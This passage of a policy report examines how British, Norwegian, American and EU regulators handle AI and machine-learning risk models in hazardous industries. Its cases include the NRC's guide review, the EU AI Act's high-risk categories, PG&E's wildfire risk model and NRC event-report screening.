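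People can also be questioned in ways that models cannot, at least when the answer depends on the plant. An engineer who calls the alarm independent can say whether they traced the cable or read a diagram. A language model can give a fluent answer to the same question without having done either. NCC Group accepts that a model may outperform people overall, but considers it unlikely to do so on every input. A company comparing the two should therefore test them on the same cases and look at which ones each gets wrong. If the model misses fewer hazards but one of them is the shared gauge, relying on the engineers may be safer, even if they miss more minor hazards.

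## How safety regulators treat learned risk models

A regulator may not accept evidence that satisfies a company's own engineers. In Britain, Norway and the United States, the authorities responsible for hazardous plants mostly apply companies' existing duties, whatever technology the companies use. The European Union has also passed a law on AI itself. Existing duties cover every model, but the company has to work out what proof it needs. A law on AI can specify that proof in advance, but only for the kinds of model listed in it.

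### Britain's goal-setting law

The Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 sets objectives and leaves companies to decide how to meet them. HSE therefore concludes that the law applies to AI as it does to any other technology. A company whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must assess the risk, including the risk of a cyber attack, and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE wants companies eventually to manage AI risk in the same way as any other risk.

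If the storage tank's owner uses a language model to draft a HAZOP and the draft wrongly calls the alarm independent of the gauge, the owner is still responsible for the error, just as if a consultant had made it. The main strength of the British approach is that Parliament did not have to foresee language models for the duty to cover them.

The duty's weakness is that it does not specify how good the draft has to be. An inspector and an owner could disagree about whether a model that finds two thirds of known hazards is good enough, and the Act would not settle the argument. HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI, a plan that an earlier version of its statement did not mention. Chambers and colleagues found that by late 2024 companies were already writing risk assessments with language models.

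HSE has also examined AI in major-hazard plants in a process safety research project supported by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. HSE has worked with the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency on a regulatory sandbox for AI in nuclear installations. In a sandbox, companies and regulators work through a proposed use together before anyone depends on it.

HSE has two other plans for 2026/27 that could help with the shortage of accident data. It is investigating ways to share data, including anonymised feeds, and will consult on changes to the rules for reporting injuries and dangerous occurrences.

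### Norway's barriers

In *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor* (2024), Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, also starts by making the company's management responsible for the safe use of AI. It then relies on a principle that runs through its regulations, that no single fault may lead to unacceptable consequences. Independent protection layers, which the Norwegians call barriers, must stop a failure from becoming an accident.

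Havtil commissioned DNV to work out what this means for AI. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that any AI system will sometimes be wrong and considers what would stop the consequences of its errors. An operator might override the system, or a separate safety function might shut the process down. Either way, something has to detect the danger without depending on the software that caused it. An operator watching a display fed by the same faulty data as the AI may see nothing unusual, and a model that meets an unfamiliar situation may not raise an alarm.

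This approach sets very different requirements for different types of software. The standards for safety functions are so strict that Markussen and colleagues do not expect AI to be used for them in the near future. The requirements for control software are much looser because independent safety functions back it up. Advisory software also faces few requirements, which Markussen and colleagues describe as a possible problem. They recommend that people with relevant expertise check documents written by AI, such as procedures and specifications.

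Barriers work well against a model that gives an operator bad advice during filling, but less well against a learned risk model that a company uses to decide how many barriers it needs. If the model underestimates how often overfills will happen and the company decides against a second trip, that trip won't be there to stop an overfill.

Havtil's guidance on risk management partly fills this gap. In it, Havtil tells companies not to base decisions on risk analyses alone, and warns that they often dismiss an incident as improbable based on weak assumptions. That warning applies equally to a neural network's estimate and a borrowed figure of 0.1 failures a year.

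Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), three safety specialists at the oil company Equinor, want to keep AI within this system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, they distinguish three roles for AI. It can be a barrier, for example by shutting down equipment, monitor the condition of other barriers, or help people with tasks that a barrier depends on, such as diagnosing a fault during a flood of alarms. For each role, engineers can ask how the AI would strengthen or weaken a barrier at a particular installation.

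Ringstad and colleagues criticise other approaches for testing a model in isolation, for setting so many requirements that companies would struggle to comply, or for assuming that human oversight will work. Equinor has an interest in avoiding new requirements because it would have to meet them. But the criticism of isolated testing is consistent with the performance of the leak detector, which did well only at familiar flow rates. Ringstad and colleagues admit that engineers still lack practical tools for applying the approach the paper proposes.

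### The NRC's review of its guides

The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, checked whether its existing rules were adequate for AI. According to the NRC, the review began in June 2023 and covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. The resulting report, published in October 2024, found the framework generally sufficient, though some areas needed clarification.

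Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports potential gaps in 71 guides, about one in seven. The gaps fell into eight categories, including "implied manual actions", where a guide seems to assume a person will do something. Other categories concerned special computations, periodic testing and software for critical applications. Existing AI standards from professional societies did not readily fill the gaps.

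An NRC working group then compared nine ways to respond. Writing new regulations and changing nothing were both among the four least preferred. The group favoured guidance, ranging from an internal desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide on AI for every subject. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, both applicants and NRC reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. The finding that the framework is sufficient therefore means that the NRC can probably leave its regulations alone, but nuclear companies may still not know what evidence to submit.

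The NRC has made more progress with models that monitor the condition of equipment. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, describes a way to decide how closely to examine them. Staff would consider four factors:

- how much the equipment matters to the plant's risk
- whether the model describes the equipment's condition, diagnoses a fault or predicts one
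- what could happen if the model failed
- whether the method is proven or new

A familiar method that describes the vibration of an office ventilation fan would need little scrutiny, while a new neural network that predicts when an emergency cooling valve will stick would need much more, especially if the station wanted to rely on it to test the valve less often. NRC staff are also developing a framework for machine learning that monitors passive components, which work without moving parts. The framework would cover the model's autonomy, reliability and explainability.

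At the same meeting, the software company Metroscope proposed using the demonstrated performance of diagnostic tools to update the inputs to risk assessments and reduce "unwarranted conservatism". A station could then claim a lower risk because its monitoring was good. The NRC would have to decide whether the tool's record came from faults like those in the risk assessment or mostly from common ones that are easier to detect.

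A separate NRC notice could affect hazard studies written by language models, although it does not mention AI. The notice, *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026), announced draft guidance in August for staff who review probabilistic risk assessments and "other systematic risk evaluations". *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (Reckley, 2026) explains that Part 53, a set of licensing rules, lets a company use a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation or a combination. Reckley's examples of systematic techniques include HAZOP, FMEA and LOPA. If companies rely on a HAZOP for more of a reactor's safety argument, any hazard that a language model leaves out of its draft will matter more.

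The NRC's website now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that the agency is changing its terms because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, and that both terms refer to the same technologies. The new term therefore includes small models, such as one trained on a pump's vibration readings.

### Who must carry out an American hazard analysis

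American chemical plants face a more specific federal requirement, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that led companies to carry out so many hazard studies in the 1990s. The rule applies to plants that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals, but it generally exempts petrol in ordinary atmospheric tanks like the one in the example.

The rule requires a team with expertise in engineering and in operating the process to carry out the hazard analysis. At least one member must be an employee with experience of that particular process, and one must know the analysis method, such as HAZOP or FMEA. A team with the same range of expertise must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years.

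A language model can draft rows, search past incidents and record the discussion, but it cannot replace the experienced employee. A risk figure that updates every day also does not remove the duty to revalidate the study. Both limits suit people who think humans should make the judgements.

However, OSHA's rule specifies who must be on the team but not how much independent searching the team must do. A company could assemble the right people for a day, have them approve a model's draft and argue that it had complied. If engineers find far fewer hazards after reading a draft, as Siddique's theory predicts, having the required experts on the team would do little good. OSHA could reduce this risk by asking companies to record which hazards the team found before it saw the model's output.

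### When the EU AI Act would apply

The case for separate rules is strongest where existing ones are vague. Markussen and colleagues found no standards or guidelines written for the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry, so each company has to work out its own requirements. A small firm with no machine learning specialists may do this badly. A common list of tests and documents would give such a firm a minimum to meet and inspectors something definite to check.

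The EU AI Act requires companies that develop or operate AI systems it classes as high-risk to have risk management and quality assurance. They must also meet requirements for testing, performance, data and documentation, and the people who run the system must be able to understand and verify its decisions.

A system can count as high-risk in two main ways. It can be a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws, such as those on machinery and on equipment for explosive atmospheres, and that an outside body has to assess before sale. Its use can also be on a list that includes safety components in the management and operation of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies.

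The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A program that drafts hazard studies could meet the second part of this definition, since a hazard left out of the study can lead to an explosion, but it must also be a component of a product or of an AI system. A worksheet drafted before a plant is built is hardly part of the plant's operation. The Act's preamble similarly describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or the people around it.

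There are also exemptions for some of the listed uses, including AI that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a person's assessment. Markussen and colleagues conclude that advisory, planning and condition-monitoring systems may fall into a grey area. Here is how the Act would probably treat several uses:

| Use | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model shuts a valve at a gas supply terminal to prevent a leak | Yes | It performs a safety function in the supply of gas |
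| A model gives the terminal's staff a live risk figure | Unclear | It only advises, but the advice may strongly influence their decisions |
| A language model drafts rows for the terminal's full HAZOP team | No | It prepares for an assessment that people make |
| A language model drafts a HAZOP at a chemical plant | No | The plant is not on the list, and the program is not part of a regulated product |
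| A model sorts job applications at the same plant | Yes | The list includes recruitment |

The last two rows show why Ringstad and colleagues object that the Act's idea of risk, which they link to threats to social and human values, differs from the one used in major-accident prevention. A chemical company might have to document its recruitment software in detail but face no AI-specific duties for a model that influences whether a reactor gets a second trip system. The company's ordinary safety duties would still cover the reactor model.

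The exemption for preparatory work also depends on how people use a draft. If the terminal's owner cuts the workshop to a single day because the draft exists, the model is doing much of the assessment, and the owner would find it harder to call the model's work preparatory. Under the Act, a system put to a new, high-risk use must meet all the high-risk requirements, even if nobody has altered the software.

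Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties were to start in August 2026 for most listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should confirm the current timetable before planning around either set of dates.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is narrower. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function. That would include an emergency stop that kept learning in service. The wording is unclear about whether this covers a model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes. A program that drafts a machine's hazard study performs no safety function in the machine, so the requirement would not cover it.

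### A wildfire model under review in California

The most detailed public example of a regulator questioning a particular model comes from electricity distribution, where power lines can start wildfires when they fall or touch branches. California's large utilities use risk models to decide which lines to strengthen, bury or clear of trees. They must submit plans for this work to a state regulator, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety.

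Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) introduced a machine learning model of wildfire risk in 2021. The model used the weather, vegetation and equipment at each place along the network to estimate the probability of a fire starting there, then multiplied that by the likely damage. PG&E paid the consultancy E3 to review it. *E3 Review of PG&E's 2021 Wildfire Distribution Risk Model* (Orans, DeBenedictis and colleagues, 2021) reports that PG&E had records of 850 ignitions involving power lines and 470 involving vegetation. After PG&E excluded those outside the fire season or outside the most fire-prone districts, 240 and 220 remained.

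PG&E tested the model on ignitions from 2019 and reported the results as the area under the ROC curve. This score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen place where a fire started as riskier than a randomly chosen place where none did. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Score on 2019 ignitions |
|---|---|
| PG&E's previous model | 0.50 |
| New model, ignitions involving power lines | 0.74 |
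| New model, ignitions involving vegetation | 0.64 |

The old model had been no better than guessing, so the new one was a clear improvement. But Orans and colleagues point out that two models with the same score can differ greatly in how well they identify the riskiest places. PG&E could treat only the top few per cent of its ignition risk first, so it needed a model that was accurate there.

They also asked how the model had changed where PG&E chose to work. PG&E could not list the changes, because it kept no formal record of its plans before and after using the model. The results matched the judgement of PG&E's specialists but did not yet add much to what they had already told the company. PG&E had also left out some factors to keep the model simple, so the company could not use it to compare the benefits of different measures, such as stronger wires and tree clearance. Orans and colleagues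 still judged the model suitable for its narrow purpose of showing where to work.

PG&E's *Wildfire Distribution Risk Model Version 4 (WDRM v4) Documentation* (2024) explains that the model calculates the ignition probability in two steps. It first estimates the chance that a piece of equipment fails during a fire season, then the chance that the failure starts a fire. If a transformer had a 5% chance of failing and 2% of such failures started fires, its chance of starting a fire would be 1 in 1,000 per season. Separating the steps lets PG&E learn from failures, which are much more common than fires.

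The new version also spread the estimated risk over more miles of line. In the fire-prone districts, 80% of the risk was on 10,000 miles of line under version 3 and on 14,600 miles under version 4. PG&E attributes the change mainly to its revised estimates of damage, and says that a new version does not make plans based on an older one incorrect. That may be true for places near the top of both rankings, but a plan to remove 80% of the risk would now have to cover 46% more miles of line.

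### What the regulator asked PG&E to change

The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *Energy Safety Issues Revision Notice for PG&E’s 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* listed 12 critical issues that PG&E had to correct before the regulator would consider approving the plan. One was that the plan did not properly represent how PG&E set its priorities. The company chose work by risk per mile, and the regulator told it to revise two tables to match.

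The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. For example, a 10-mile section with a total risk score of 50 would rank above a 1-mile section with a score of 20 by total risk, but below it by risk per mile, because its score per mile is only 5. PG&E responded with a new table of the riskiest sections, selected from the 11,800 that version 4 covers.

The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety approved Pacific Gas and Electric's wildfire mitigation plan in February 2026. Its *Energy Safety Issues Approval of Pacific Gas and Electric’s 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation* (2026) mentions the utility's plans to use more machine learning to find equipment that needs repair. The office approved Southern California Edison's plan later that month. Its *Energy Safety Issues Approval of Southern California Edison’s 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation Base* (2026) lists the company's risk models among the things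 the company must improve. The regulator was therefore willing to approve a plan while the utility's risk model still needed work, which is reasonable if the utility would strengthen many of the same lines under any sensible model.

### Winds beyond the models' range

In January 2025 the Palisades and Eaton fires killed 31 people in Los Angeles County and destroyed more than 16,000 structures. The regulator asked an expert panel, the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board, whether the utilities' models adequately considered such extreme conditions. The board's *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (final staff draft, May 2026) examined how three utilities estimate the damage from a fire.

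The utilities simulate fires using weather from selected days in the past. PG&E uses 571 days from 2003 to 2022, and San Diego Gas and Electric uses 125 from 2013 to 2021. Past days have realistic combinations of wind, heat and dryness, but they leave out conditions that have not happened yet.

A second problem is that the simulations rely on equations that researchers fitted to laboratory fires in winds below 12 miles an hour, which correspond to about 30 miles an hour outdoors. Gusts during the Los Angeles fires reached 70 to 80 miles an hour, and nearly 100 in places. Strong winds also carry burning embers far ahead of a fire, and the basic equations do not explicitly include this effect. The equations are older than machine learning models, but PG&E trains its damage model partly on the simulations, so their errors can carry over into the model.

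The Board's staff found no reason to recommend changes to the models utilities use day to day, such as when deciding whether to cut off power before a storm. Those models use current forecasts, and meteorologists and field crews also inform the decision. For long-term planning, the draft distinguishes between using a model to rank lines and using its absolute risk values to compare costs and benefits. If extreme winds made fires twice as destructive everywhere and the model didn't account for this, the ranking would stay the same, but the calculated benefit of burying a line would be half what it should be.

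The usual way of averaging outcomes can also hide extremes. If a utility gives 571 days equal weight and adds one that is ten times as destructive as the average, the expected damage rises by less than 2%. To see how this affects priorities, compare two lines with equal chances of starting a fire:

| Line | Damage if a fire starts | Expected damage | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 99% of fires, 1,000 in the other 1% | 19.9 | 1,000 |
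| B | Always 25 | 25 | 25 |

Line B ranks first by expected damage, and line A ranks first by the worst case. The Board's staff recommend that the regulator require utilities to compare the two rankings. They also recommend treating absolute risk values with caution and testing other ways to estimate damage, which could include machine learning. A learned model might represent embers better than the old equations, but it would have very few fires as extreme as those in Los Angeles to learn from.

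The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board's *Recommendations to the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety* (2025) had already advised the regulator to make utilities compare several fire simulations, report a range of outcomes and use sensible precision. Some utilities reported risk to as many as 15 decimal places, although even the updated simulations had an average error of 37% in predicting how fast a fire spreads.

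Technosylva, which supplies the simulations, objected to parts of the 2026 draft. It argued that its models handle wind-driven fires well and cited a 2023 study. The staff replied that the study counted any wind above 18.6 miles an hour as high. Technosylva also argued that researchers consider an error of about 35% in a fire's speed reasonable. The staff accepted that this error might be tolerable for emergency decisions, when experts can correct the results, but not for planning. They suggested judging the models by whether they predict the area that burns, since the damage estimates depend on it.

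Even so, these reviews did not test the whole risk calculation. Orans and colleagues examined PG&E's ignition model without validating the fire simulations, and the Board's 2026 draft examined the damage estimates but not the chance of ignition. PG&E's model also covers only June to November, so it would not count a fire in January, when the Los Angeles fires started. Those fires were outside PG&E's territory, but they are a reason to check whether the model's season is still long enough.

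A regulator of chemical plants would find some of this harder to copy, because depots have very few overfills to test a model against, while California's utilities have hundreds of ignitions. The regulator could still ask which decisions a model had changed, whether the ranking holds under a different measure of risk, and how far the conditions that matter lie outside the data.

### Models that help regulators

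Regulators have started to use learned models in their own work. Homiack's *Advancing NRC Event Analysis* describes a program that looks for human error in the event reports that nuclear stations send to the NRC. The training data came from 14,533 records covering 1993 to 2017. The program uses a simple statistical method that weighs each word separately. Words such as "crew" and "briefing" raise the estimated probability that an event involved human error, while "corrosion" and "lightning" lower it.

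NRC staff review about 137 reports in an average year. With the program, the results would be:

| | Program flags it | Program sets it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Report involves human error | 43 | 2 |
| Report does not | 71 | 21 |

Staff would read the 114 flagged reports and skip the other 23, which saves 17% of the work. If they skipped 23 reports at random, they would miss about eight relevant ones, compared with about two using the program. The saving is small because Homiack designed the program to miss as little as possible. That seems the right priority for safety research, although the NRC would need to check some of the rejected reports each year to see whether the program was still missing so few.

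The NRC is also working with French and German organisations on a method for using language processing in nuclear oversight, and has studied machine learning for planning inspections. Its *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* includes finding patterns and trends that could help staff address safety problems early. NRC staff have a generative AI tool for reviewing applications to raise a reactor's power. Nakanishi writes in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* that the tool works from selected documents and prepared prompts, and supports professional judgement without replacing it.

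Automation bias can also affect a regulator's reviewers, and the regulator and the company may use similar language models. If the company's model misses the shared gauge in a hazard study, the regulator's model may miss it too, and the second review would add less protection than it appears to.

Choosing which sites to inspect may be a more promising use of machine learning. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied an OSHA programme that chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which let them compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that OSHA had not inspected. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. Using machine learning, they estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections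 would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

That result concerns injuries at work, which are common enough to predict. Major accidents are too rare for that, and a refinery can have few injuries while its alarms and automatic shutdown systems deteriorate. A regulator that used the same model to choose which major-hazard sites to inspect could send inspectors to the plants with the most falls and cuts rather than to those most likely to have an explosion.
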